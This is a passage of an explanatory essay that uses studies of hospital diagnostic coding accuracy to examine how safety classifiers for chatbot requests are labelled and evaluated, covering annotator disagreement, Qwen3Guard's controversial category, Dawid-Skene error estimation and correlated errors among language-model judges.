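The first errors can come from the conversation with the patient. Someone who had a headache, dizziness and slightly disturbed vision might mention only the headache. They might not have noticed the change in vision, and the clinician may not ask about it.

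The clinician then has to make a diagnosis. The symptoms of a TIA have several other possible causes and disappear within 24 hours. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm that one had happened, so the diagnosis depended on the clinician's judgement. In the studies they cite, clinicians agreed in only 57% of cases, with a kappa just over 0.40. Cancer is easier to diagnose because a pathologist can examine the tumour.

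Next, the clinician writes the diagnosis down. One doctor might call a stroke an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another a "cerebrovascular accident". Both terms are technically correct, but the ninth revision of the ICD gives them different codes, 431 and 436. Doctors also leave things out. Omissions made up more than 40% of doctors' errors in a 1985 study of 1,829 records from American veterans' hospitals, cited by O'Malley and colleagues.

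Coders can use only what is in the record when they code. Some hospitals start coding before the patient leaves so that they can bill sooner, and the coder may then miss late test results. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* covers 16,439 patients tested for the virus at seven Australian hospitals. Of the 2,759 who tested positive, 378 (13.7%) had no influenza code. Coding was more accurate when the result arrived before the patient went home.

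Finally, the coder picks the codes. Even when the recorded diagnosis is correct, a coder may use a general code where the record supports a specific one, or list the right codes in the wrong order. A novice might also code a patient's kidney failure and high blood pressure separately, where an experienced coder would check whether they are connected and, if so, use the single code for the combination. Coders can also deliberately choose a code that pays more. The doctor is supposed to catch mistakes when signing off the diagnoses, but a busy doctor may barely check them.

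A request classifier does only the last two of these jobs, reading the text and choosing the category. If the nurse in the earlier example doesn't say why she wants to know about warfarin, the classifier can't get the reason from a follow-up question or a later test result.

### Errors that a chart review misses

Most accuracy studies treat the doctor's written diagnosis as correct. They measure how faithfully the codes reflect the record, so if a coder correctly translates a wrong diagnosis, the code counts as accurate.

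To measure errors across the whole process, from diagnosis to data entry, researchers need patients whose correct diagnosis they already know. *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems* (2004) used 45 trained actors, who went to doctors with the symptoms of four common outpatient conditions. The clinics' data contained the right main diagnosis for 57% of visits. The doctor had made the wrong diagnosis in 13% of visits, the form was missing in 8%, and there was a data entry error in 22%. Accuracy for secondary diagnoses was only 27%.

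These were outpatient visits, which often involve less paperwork than a hospital stay, so the breakdown of the errors is more useful than the overall rate of 43%, which may not apply to hospitals. Paperwork caused 30 of the 43 percentage points, and an auditor with access to the doctors' notes could have found most of those mistakes. The auditor would probably have missed the errors behind the other 13 points, because the notes and the data would have contained the same wrong diagnosis. UCSF (2004), the Californian university that publicised the study, describes the use of actors as relatively accurate but expensive and complicated, which may be why most researchers use charts instead.

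Tests of request classifiers have the same limitation. If the annotator who sets the reference label sees only the message, the test can't detect cases where both the annotator and the classifier misjudged what the user wanted.

### What the British reviews found

*A systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Campbell and colleagues, 2001) covers 21 British studies that compared routine hospital codes with patients' case notes. The median accuracy was 91% for diagnoses and 69.5% for operations or procedures. Burns and colleagues (2012) reviewed 32 British studies, some of which used a clinical registry instead of case notes as the reference. The overall median accuracy was 83.2%, and individual studies ranged from 50.5% to 97.8%.

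Burns and colleagues also compared studies from before and after the introduction of payment by results, which England phased in during the early 2000s. Hospitals had worked under annual contracts, but under this policy they receive a set price for each treated patient, and the price depends on the codes. The median accuracy of the main diagnosis was 73.8% before the change and 96.0% after it.

Payment may have caused part of this rise. Hospitals had a reason to train their coders and check their work once missing or vague codes cost them money. In the United States, where Medicare began to pay by DRG in 1983, recoders agreed with the hospital's main diagnosis, to the third digit of the code, in 73.2% of cases in 1977 and 78.2% in 1985, a much smaller improvement.

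The British figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect, though, because they do not follow the same hospitals over time. The earlier and later studies covered different departments and may have defined accuracy differently. Campbell and colleagues' review, published before payment by results began, found a median accuracy of 91% for diagnoses. That is 17 points higher than Burns and colleagues' figure for the main diagnosis in the earlier period. Since two reviews of the same country differ that much about the years before the change, the choice of studies could account for much of the 22-point rise.

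Canadian data suggest that coders can also maintain accuracy on a condition if they are always required to record it. *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* compared hospital codes for 17 conditions with nurses' reviews of charts from four Alberta hospitals. The reviews took place in three rounds, covering patients from 2003, 2015 and 2017 to 2022. Sensitivity tended to fall for 16 of the conditions. For heart failure, it fell from 69% in 2003 to 53% in the last round. The exception was diabetes, for which sensitivity rose from 85.1% to 89.7%. Canadian coders must record diabetes whenever it appears in the chart, but they record most other conditions only if these meet certain clinical criteria.

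The researchers think the decline happened mainly because hospitals had more patients and coders had less time for each. Some of the apparent misses may be correct under the coding rules. A nurse who finds high blood pressure in the chart counts it as present, while a coder may have left it out because it didn't affect the stay. Payment by results probably made British hospitals more careful, but judging by the Alberta figures, clear rules and enough time seem to matter too.

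### What newer audits add

Recent audits have not consistently found low error rates. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) covers a Malaysian teaching hospital, *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* covers hospitals in Crete, and *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* covers four emergency departments in Tasmania, where clinicians assign the codes themselves.

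| Setting | What the auditors checked | Codes or cases in error |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian teaching hospital | Main diagnosis in 445 stays | 23.6% |
| Hospitals in Crete | All codes in 133,922 cases | 21.8% of cases needed a change |
| Emergency departments in Tasmania | Diagnosis codes | 4.3% incorrect, 66.8% accurate |

Tasmania's auditors had a middle category for codes that were neither accurate nor incorrect, and about 29% of codes fell into it. This is why Tasmania's error rate, at 4%, appears to be by far the lowest of the three. Counting those codes as errors would raise it to 33%, the highest of the three. Comparing error rates is therefore of little use without knowing how each audit defined an error.

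Azzeri and colleagues' audit has the most careful design. A medical officer and a coding expert determined the correct code for each stay without seeing the original, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The auditors recorded whether the discharge summary, the doctor's short account of the stay, stated the main diagnosis explicitly and in full. The coders were right in 81.4% of cases when it did, and in about 40% when it was blank, illegible or too vague. The coders' education and years of service made no statistically significant difference, but with only four coders, the study could hardly have detected one.

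However, most of the errors in that hospital (73 of the 105 wrong codes) came from complete summaries. Only 53 of the 445 summaries were incomplete. If those had been complete too, and coded as accurately as the rest, accuracy would have risen from 76% to about 81%.

CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* reports a similar problem in British hospitals, where coders under deadline pressure often relied on poor and incomplete discharge summaries.

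The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* reviewed 280 studies, most of them from rich countries. The middle half of the specificity figures ranged from 90.0% to 99.6%, and the middle half of the sensitivity figures from 44.0% to 91.4%. Hospitals seldom record a disease the patient doesn't have, but they often fail to record one the patient does have. Kang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in request classifiers on social media content.

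When a condition is rare, false codes can outnumber true ones even if specificity is high. In the last round of the Alberta reviews, specificity was at least 97.5% for every condition, yet the nurses found paralysis in only 6.7% of the patients who had a code for it.

### Exact codes and broad groups

An audit that requires the exact code will find more errors than one that accepts the right group. Injury-cause codes, for example, record how a person got hurt. In the few studies that rechecked these codes under an American version of the ICD's ninth revision, the exact code matched in about 64% of cases and the broad group matched in about 85%. So more than half of the wrong codes, about 21 of every 36, were in the right group. Nobody had systematically reviewed the evidence on the tenth revision when Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024) set out to do so in *Validity and reliability International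 Classification of Diseases-10 codes*.

The broad group is enough for some purposes. Suppose a coder records the man who took too much warfarin as a case of self-harm, when he had misread the label. A count of poisonings by anticoagulants would still be right, but a count of suicide attempts would be wrong. The nurse's question presents the same problem, since a classifier could easily recognise that it is about a drug overdose and still misjudge the intent.

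Merging categories works better for injury codes than it would for some request classifiers. Similar causes are next to each other in the ICD's tree, so a coder who makes a small mistake usually picks a nearby code. But the errors of SafeAtlas-VL, the classifier for text and images, were mostly scattered over many pairs of categories.

The number of categories also changes what an accuracy figure means. SafeAtlas-VL chose the right category from 15 options 76.7% of the time, and the coders in Azzeri and colleagues' audit chose the right main diagnosis from thousands of options 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time with 15 options and almost never with thousands. The comparison shows that a short list of categories doesn't guarantee high accuracy. It doesn't show whether the classifier or the coders are better at sorting, because the coders had more time and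 much more text to work with.

### When a wrong code changes the payment

A wrong code affects what Medicare pays for a stay only if it moves the patient into a different DRG. The *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), from the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), measured how often this happened. Hsia and colleagues also reported the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The inspectors obtained 7,050 records of Medicare stays at 239 hospitals and had clerks tape over the original codes. Specialists then coded each stay again from the full record. If the new codes led to a different DRG, a doctor who had not seen either set of codes reviewed the case.

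The DRG was wrong in 20.8% of stays. The error rate was 23.6% at small hospitals and 18.4% at mid-sized ones. The inspectors told the recoders to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgement, so a stricter audit would have found more errors. The hospital received too much money in 61.7% of the errors, more than chance would produce, so some of the upcoding may have been deliberate.

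An error in the order of the codes can be enough to change the payment. One of the inspectors' examples is a patient with chronic lung disease who enters hospital because of acute bronchitis. If the coder lists the bronchitis first, as the rules require, the stay belongs to a DRG with a weight of 0.7996. If the coder lists the lung disease first, the weight is 1.0412. At the average urban base rate for 1985, which was $2,972, the difference is

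(1.0412 − 0.7996) × $2,972 = $718

before other adjustments. Both codes are correct descriptions of the patient, so an audit that only checked whether each code was true would find nothing wrong.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the exercise with 2,451 records from 1988. The table shows the causes of the wrong DRGs in both rounds.

| Cause | 1985 records | 1988 records |
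|---|---|---|
| The doctor named a wrong or unsupported diagnosis or procedure | 48% | 63.2% |
| The diagnoses or codes were in the wrong order | 27% | 26.6% |
| The coder chose a wrong code for a correct diagnosis | 12% | 9.1% |
| Other | 13% | 1.1% |
| **Stays with a wrong DRG** | **20.8%** | **14.7%** |

The third row is the closest to what a request classifier does, and it accounts for only about 2.5% of all stays in 1985 (12% of 20.8%) and about 1.3% in 1988. Most of the errors came from the doctors' own descriptions. For example, a doctor might give acute pancreatitis as the main diagnosis for a patient whose record showed normal enzyme levels and contained no mention of pain and no order for painkillers.

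These shares probably understate how much the coders were at fault. In the 1988 round, when a stay had several errors, the recoders blamed the earliest, which favoured the coder because the doctor's diagnosis comes before the coding. Coders are also supposed to challenge a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. According to the first report, some hospitals coded only from the front sheet, where the doctor lists the diagnoses, so nobody there made that check.

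The improvement between the two rounds is also smaller than it looks, because the 1988 sample had a different mix of hospitals. When the inspectors reweighted the 1985 results to match that mix, the 1985 error rate fell from 20.8% to 18.4%, which leaves a drop of 3.7 percentage points between the rounds. Errors in 1988 no longer favoured the hospitals overall, as 50.7% led to overpayment and the rest to underpayment. Canadian recoders found a similar level of error in the early 2000s, when their corrections moved about 14% to 16% of stays to another group.

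A Malaysian audit found much higher error rates. For *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* (Zafirah, Nur and colleagues, 2018), a senior coder from outside the hospital recoded 464 stays from 2013. At least one code was wrong in 415 of them (89.4%). The main diagnosis was wrong in 49.8% of stays, and at least one secondary diagnosis was wrong in 81.3%. The corrections changed the DRG in 307 stays, or 74% of those with an error and 66% of all stays.

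This is partly because the hospital's coders worked from the admission form and the discharge summary, while the senior coder read the complete case notes. The audit therefore measured the quality of those two documents as well as the coders' skill.

According to Zafirah and colleagues, the errors would have cost the hospital 654,304 Malaysian ringgit (RM) if it had been paid by DRG. About 35% of that sum came from one newborn. The original codes put the baby in a group for babies with birth weights above 2,499 grams and no complex surgery, at a tariff of RM3,292. The corrected codes put the baby in a group for those under 1,000 grams who had complex surgery, at RM233,319. The case notes and the discharge summary gave different birth weights. Because a few errors can account for much of the total cost, an average error rate is a poor guide to the harm they do.

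Wrong codes had much less effect on payment in Crete than in Malaysia. Auditors in Crete found that 21.8% of cases needed some change to their codes, but they changed the DRG in only 6.7% (9,022 cases). Roughly three in ten cases with a coding error were therefore in the wrong group, compared with about three in four in Malaysia. This is most likely because the errors affected different codes. The main diagnosis, which largely determines the group, was wrong in 6.6% of the Cretan cases and 49.8% of the Malaysian ones. The proportion of errors that affect payment can't be worked out from the error rate alone, because it depends on which codes are wrong and how the payment rules use them.

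### How well does software assign the codes?

Software can do the coder's job of reading the record and choosing the codes. General-purpose language models were bad at this in 2024. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, a benchmark published that year, gave several models the official description of a code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but it produced exactly the right code from the American version of ICD-10 only about a third of the time. The models had to recall one string of letters and digits out of tens of thousands, without having to interpret a patient's record, and they sometimes invented codes that don't exist.

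These models are now long out of date, and developers have found a way to avoid relying on a model's memory for codes. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a search engine found candidate codes and the model chose among them. Of the 33 models tested, 28 had an F1 score above 0.8, and 10 of those scored above 0.85. Most models rarely invented codes. The test used the International Classification of Primary Care, which is much shorter than the ICD, so scores would probably be lower for hospital records. Still, the results suggest that much of the failure in 2024 came from poor memory for codes rather than poor understanding of diagnoses.

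Rare codes are harder to assign. Models are usually trained on records that already have codes, and they need examples of every code they are supposed to assign. Many ICD codes are so uncommon that a hospital may go years without using them. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation with a group of language-model agents that follow the official guidelines for human coders. It was the first system that could handle the full American ICD-10, which has more than 70,000 codes, and it achieved the best results so far on rare diagnoses. Classifiers trained on coded records were still better on common diagnoses, but they could assign only those.

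Developers of request classifiers face the same choice between a classifier trained on examples and a model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, that reads the policy each time. Experience with clinical coding suggests using the trained classifier for common categories and a model that reads the definitions for rare ones. However, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that their system consistently assigns some codes too rarely, so reading the definitions did not solve the problem of missed diagnoses.

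Work in 2026 still focuses on rare codes. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) trains one model on records from several versions of the ICD and finds that this helps most with rare codes, presumably because the model sees more examples of each disease. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) supplements the training records with medical knowledge. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) still lists invented codes, confusion between similar diagnoses and poor coverage of rare codes among the weaknesses of models without special training. In one remedy it describes, developers train a model first on the definitions of 74,260 codes and then on real clinical notes, which contain abbreviations and typing errors.

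When automated coding is scored against the codes that hospital coders originally assigned, those codes contain the kinds of errors that auditors keep finding, which limits how high even a better model can score. If a coder overlooked a patient's high blood pressure and the software noticed it, the test would count the software's answer as wrong. A system could therefore become more accurate than the hospital's coders and score lower as a result. To detect this, researchers would need to have experts recode the test records, as the American inspectors did with theirs.

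## Why do trained people label the same text differently?

Recoding by experts gives a reliable reference only if other experts would have chosen the same codes. Misset and colleagues found that experts in French intensive care often chose different ones. They drew 100 records at random from a research database and sent each to two senior doctors from other intensive care units. These doctors had trained on the same national coding guidelines and did not see the treating doctor's codes.

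Both outside doctors matched the treating doctor's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. The comparison ignored code order, so a diagnosis that an outside doctor listed second still counted as a match. Of all codes assigned, 52% came from one doctor alone, 30% from two, and 18% from all three. Overall kappa was just 0.26.

The doctors agreed much better on septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, when any code in that broad category counted. Kappa was between 0.69 and 0.77, depending on the pair of doctors, compared with 0.25 to 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common specific code. The breadth of the category can't be the whole explanation, because the two outside doctors reached 0.82 on a specific code for coma, which is probably easier to recognise in a record. The septicaemia result is also less reassuring than it looks, because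 much of the agreement came from the 85 patients for whom nobody chose it. At least one doctor coded it in the other 15 patients, but all three did so in only 6.

The study was small, and its coders were doctors, not professional coders. The treating doctor knew the patient, while the outside doctors had only two or three pages to read. That could explain why the outside doctors disagreed with the treating doctor, but not why they disagreed with each other, since they had the same pages. Misset and colleagues suggest that the guidelines' list of 662 codes may be too long to use reliably.

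People still disagree when the list of codes is much shorter. At a children's emergency department in Vancouver, doctors give each visit one of three billing codes, depending on how complex it was. In *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment* (Park, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), an auditor recoded 150 of these visits from the records and agreed with the doctors on 68.7%. Money probably doesn't explain the disagreements, because the doctors' pay did not depend on the codes, and in 27 of the 47 disagreements the doctor had chosen the lower code.

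Professional coders can do better, at least on broad categories. In *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance* (2011), McKenzie, Scott and colleagues had a coding auditor recode 923 children's stays at 20 hospitals in Queensland. The auditor and the original coders agreed with a kappa of 0.818 on whether a stay involved definite maltreatment, possible maltreatment or unintentional injury. They agreed less on the type of maltreatment. The original coders had recorded 86.5% of the sexual abuse cases that the auditor found, 61.4% of the neglect cases, and only 2 of the 25 psychological abuse cases. The researchers deliberately included many maltreatment cases, so overall agreement might differ in an ordinary sample.

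### What causes the disagreements?

Two people can disagree because the text is vague, the definitions overlap, or they apply different thresholds, and none of these is simply an error. They can also disagree because one of them made a careless mistake.

When a text is vague, the labeller has to guess. In 33 of the Queensland cases, the coder and the auditor disagreed on whether to record any maltreatment at all. All of those records mentioned some sign of risk, but none made clear whether maltreatment had occurred. In Vancouver, the auditor marked seven records as poorly documented and noted which code a fuller record would have justified. In two of the seven, the doctor had chosen that code. The nurse's question about warfarin is also too vague to label without guessing.

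When category definitions overlap, two people can understand a text the same way and still label it differently. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of the technology company Cisco studied annotators who were supposed to decide, for one category at a time, whether a conversation belonged to it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), they found that the annotators often chose a neighbouring category instead, such as Financial Harm when Non-Violent Crime also applied. Similarly, one annotator could label the nurse's question as medical advice and another as self-harm, even though both think it involves both topics.

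People with different thresholds may understand the text and the definitions the same way but want different amounts of evidence. In Queensland, the auditor found definite maltreatment in 52 cases that the original coder had called possible, and the reverse happened in 19. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged the same prompts and responses. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Even if all 103 were among the 161, the two would still disagree on 58 pairs.

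Trained people sometimes label the same text differently because one of them was careless, for example by missing a line of the record or ignoring the instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some annotators who were supposed to judge only a chatbot's reply called it unsafe when the user had written something harmful. Clearer instructions and spot checks can fix such mistakes. They do much less for the other causes of disagreement, which require more information, better definitions or a policy decision.

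### How much do people disagree about harm?

People who label chatbot conversations disagree about as often as the Vancouver doctors and their auditor. Ghosh and colleagues employed 12 annotators for AEGIS2.0 and collected at least three labels for each item. Agreement was only about 74%, even though project leads audited samples of the work and the annotators trained as a group about every two weeks.

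In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train and test safety classifiers. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of prompts, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.45 if about half of the prompts were harmful. They changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancel out, so comparing only the total number of harmful prompts would barely show that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

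Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of prompts designed to hide a harmful purpose, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts. The paper attributes the difference to the disguise fooling automated labellers more than people. If so, some of these changes corrected mistakes in the original labels.

Automated labellers also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that judge chatbot answers and found a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and of 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs. The overall trends were similar with each classifier, so disagreement over individual items may matter less to a researcher comparing averages than to a user whose request is blocked.

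An older dataset, DICES, shows who disagrees with whom. It contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and includes details such as the raters' age and education. Safety experts also gave each conversation a reference label. Oesterling and colleagues used the dataset to infer the unwritten rules that each person seemed to follow. They listed features of each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then fitted simple rules that predicted each person's labels from those features, and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

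Some differences pointed to cases the written policy didn't settle. When a user made an offensive remark and the chatbot changed the subject, the experts called the reply safe, but some annotators thought the chatbot should have objected. Other annotators disliked it when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

Other differences were related to the annotators' backgrounds. When the chatbot in one conversation suggested tea for a cough, annotators with a college education labelled it unsafe, apparently because they considered it medical advice, while those with less education labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference, and 350 conversations are too few to say much about any one topic. But most demographic groups objected to some conversations that the majority considered safe, and training a classifier on majority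 votes would leave those objections out.

### Do more detailed definitions help?

Berlin and Swanda think most published definitions are too short. They wrote a long document for each category, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples; the one on harassment has more than 300 lines. Three people and three language models then applied the same documents to 392 conversations from the HarmBench dataset. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous about whether a conversation showed harmful intent.

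| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Language models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, so annotators have many boundaries to remember. The low figures for hate speech may partly reflect the use of HarmBench, which has no hate speech category, so most of its conversations are probably easy to rule out.

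Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. That would also help explain why hospital coders disagree despite a 121-page rulebook. Language models reread the whole document every time, and the long version helped them. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24 of every 1,000 cases with a paragraph-long definition, and in 1 of every 1,000 with the full document.

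This shows that the models became more consistent, but not that their labels were right. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining conflicts between the strongest models and found that most were truly ambiguous. Each model cited a different rule from the same document. A person could settle the case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, as a labeller must with the nurse.

### How Qwen3Guard labels controversial cases

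A developer can also give borderline cases their own label, as Ghosh and colleagues did by letting annotators choose "Needs Caution". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team that label text safe, unsafe or controversial. The team calls content controversial when its harmfulness depends on the context or application. The training data contained few such examples, so the team used disagreements between models to find more.

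The team split its training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, each with a different proportion of safe and unsafe examples. An early experiment had shown that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, so the different mixes produced one strict model and one loose model. (The team's report is inconsistent about which mix produced the strict one.) The team then labelled the second half with both models and marked any text that received conflicting labels as controversial. It repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to help correct the remaining errors.

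A controversial label therefore means that a text falls between a strict and a loose threshold, not that people disagreed about it. The method could also miss a message like the nurse's if both models treated it the same way.

Users of the classifier can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows how this choice changes the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score on sets of English prompts. Aegis is the predecessor of AEGIS2.0.

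| Test set | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |

The classifier's output is identical in both columns. Strict mode lowers its score by 12.5 points on OpenAI's set and raises it by 15.4 on Aegis, because the people who labelled Aegis took a stricter view of borderline prompts. The choice of mode hardly matters on SimpleSafetyTests, where almost every case is clear.

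The team's headline average for this version is 90.0 across seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode scored better on each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86. A developer with a settled policy should expect a result closer to 86, because real users' messages don't come with a score that shows which mode to use.

### What a measured error contains

A classifier can lose accuracy on a test either by making mistakes or by following a different policy from the people who labelled the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, of which 150 are borderline, and its creators label all 150 safe. One classifier follows a stricter policy perfectly, so it flags all 150 and scores 85%. Another follows the creators' policy but gets 100 clear cases wrong, so it scores 90%. The second classifier ranks higher, although it is the only one that misapplied its policy.

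Published comparisons could contain errors of this kind. On OpenAI's moderation set, HaloGuard's F1 is 14.7 points higher than GLiGuard's. Qwen3Guard's F1 changes by nearly as much there depending on how controversial cases are treated, so differences in policy could explain much of the gap between the other two. A developer could check by relabeling a sample of the test set under its own policy and scoring the clear and borderline cases separately.

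Unreliable labels also limit the score that a good classifier can reach, as they do in automated clinical coding. A classifier that reproduced the new WildGuardMix labels exactly would score only 72.5% against the old ones.

Labels can also apply to the wrong unit of text, such as a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could count as unsafe because of the user's message even when the chatbot refused. When the team trained a classifier to judge replies using only those labels, it did no better than chance. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports a similar mismatch between labels for prompts and labels for whole exchanges, mostly because malicious prompts often received safe responses.

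Using a single expert as the reference doesn't avoid these problems. Walter and Irwig, in a review of ways to estimate error rates, note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, but that this biases the error rates of everyone else. Suppose two people sort requests into harmful and safe, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

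0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If one of two trained people provides the reference labels, the other appears to be right only 82% of the time. In their Vancouver study, Park and colleagues treated the auditor's codes as the standard, so the auditor may have been mistaken about some of the 31% of codes that look wrong.

### Estimating errors without a reference label

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates without assuming that any labeller is right. They developed the method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their example used anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients on a four-point scale.

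People who are often right tend to agree with one another, so the pattern of agreement is some evidence of how accurate each person is. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 1,000 requests as harmful or safe. Ana agrees with Ben on 660 requests and with Chloe on 660, while Ben and Chloe agree on 580. For simplicity, assume each person's accuracy is the same for harmful and safe requests.

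If Ana is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rewritten as

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

With c for Chloe's accuracy, the three pairs give three equations:

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.32

(2a − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.32

(2b − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.16

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so a = 0.9. Ana is right 90% of the time, and the other equations give 70% for both Ben and Chloe. The equations would also hold if all three were usually wrong, with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30%, so we have to assume that labellers do better than chance.

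These estimates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and Ana calls one harmful while Ben and Chloe call it safe. If it is harmful, the probability of those three labels is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is safe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that the request is harmful is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%.

The full method allows for any number of categories and for people who are better at some than at others. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the observed labels as

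L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true category is k, yᵢⱼ is the label person j gave to item i, and θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ) is the probability that person j gives that label when the true category is k. Each person's θ values form a confusion matrix.

The EM algorithm looks for the values that make L as large as possible. It can start with majority votes as a rough guess at the truth and count how often each person departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each item is to belong to each category, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

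### When labellers make the same mistakes

The formula multiplies the labellers' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent once the true category is known. Suppose Ben and Chloe learned the task from the same flawed examples. Each is still right 70% of the time and still agrees with Ana on 660 requests, but they now agree with each other on 900. The same equations then give

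(2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.128

which puts Ana's accuracy at 68%, and Ben's and Chloe's at 95%. The method has mistaken the best labeller for the worst. When Ana alone calls a request harmful, it now puts the probability that she is right at less than 1%. The correct figure is 78%, provided that Ana's mistakes are independent of the other two's.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three language models, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes the models are independent chooses the opposite label from one that accounts for the overlap, even when it starts with each model's correct accuracy.

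Clinical coders can also violate the assumption that raters make errors independently. In a study by Misset and colleagues, two outside doctors had the same training and read the same pages. On acute respiratory failure, they agreed more with each other (kappa 0.42) than with the doctor who had treated the patient (0.25 and 0.26). If something was missing from the record, both would probably miss it, and Dawid and Skene's method could count their agreement as evidence that the treating doctor was wrong.

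The problem is probably worse for language models, which now supply many of the reference labels for safety tests. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that these models share training texts, benchmarks and methods, so their errors may depend on each other in many ways. Unless the errors are independent, researchers can't determine exact error rates from agreement alone, only a range of possible values.

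Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

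9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and estimated accuracy.

Kohli's task was different from labelling harm, and some of the models' "errors" were readings that many of the 100 people shared. But there is little reason to expect models to judge more independently when they label safety. Zhang and colleagues took SafePyramid's reference labels from a vote of three language models, and the Qwen team had several versions of its own models vote on training labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the dependence between such judges partly to shared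 model families, so votes among versions of one model may add especially little evidence. Zhang's team and the Qwen team both checked their labels against human judgements, which is better evidence of accuracy than the models' agreement.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every item has one true category. Pullin and colleagues add the qualification "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", and the warfarin question may not meet that condition. If two annotators consistently treat such questions as self-harm and a third treats them as medical advice, the method will probably rate the third as inaccurate. But that annotator may be following a different policy, and the developer has to decide which policy is right before anyone can count the errors.

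## What does an error rate mean when harmful requests are rare?

Once a developer has settled its policy, it can measure its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, but these aren't enough to work out how often a flag is right. That also depends on prevalence, the share of all requests that are truly harmful. Half of the examples in Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD are harmful. A chatbot that people mostly use for homework, code and emails probably receives very few harmful requests, so a much larger share of the same classifier's flags will be wrong.

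### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
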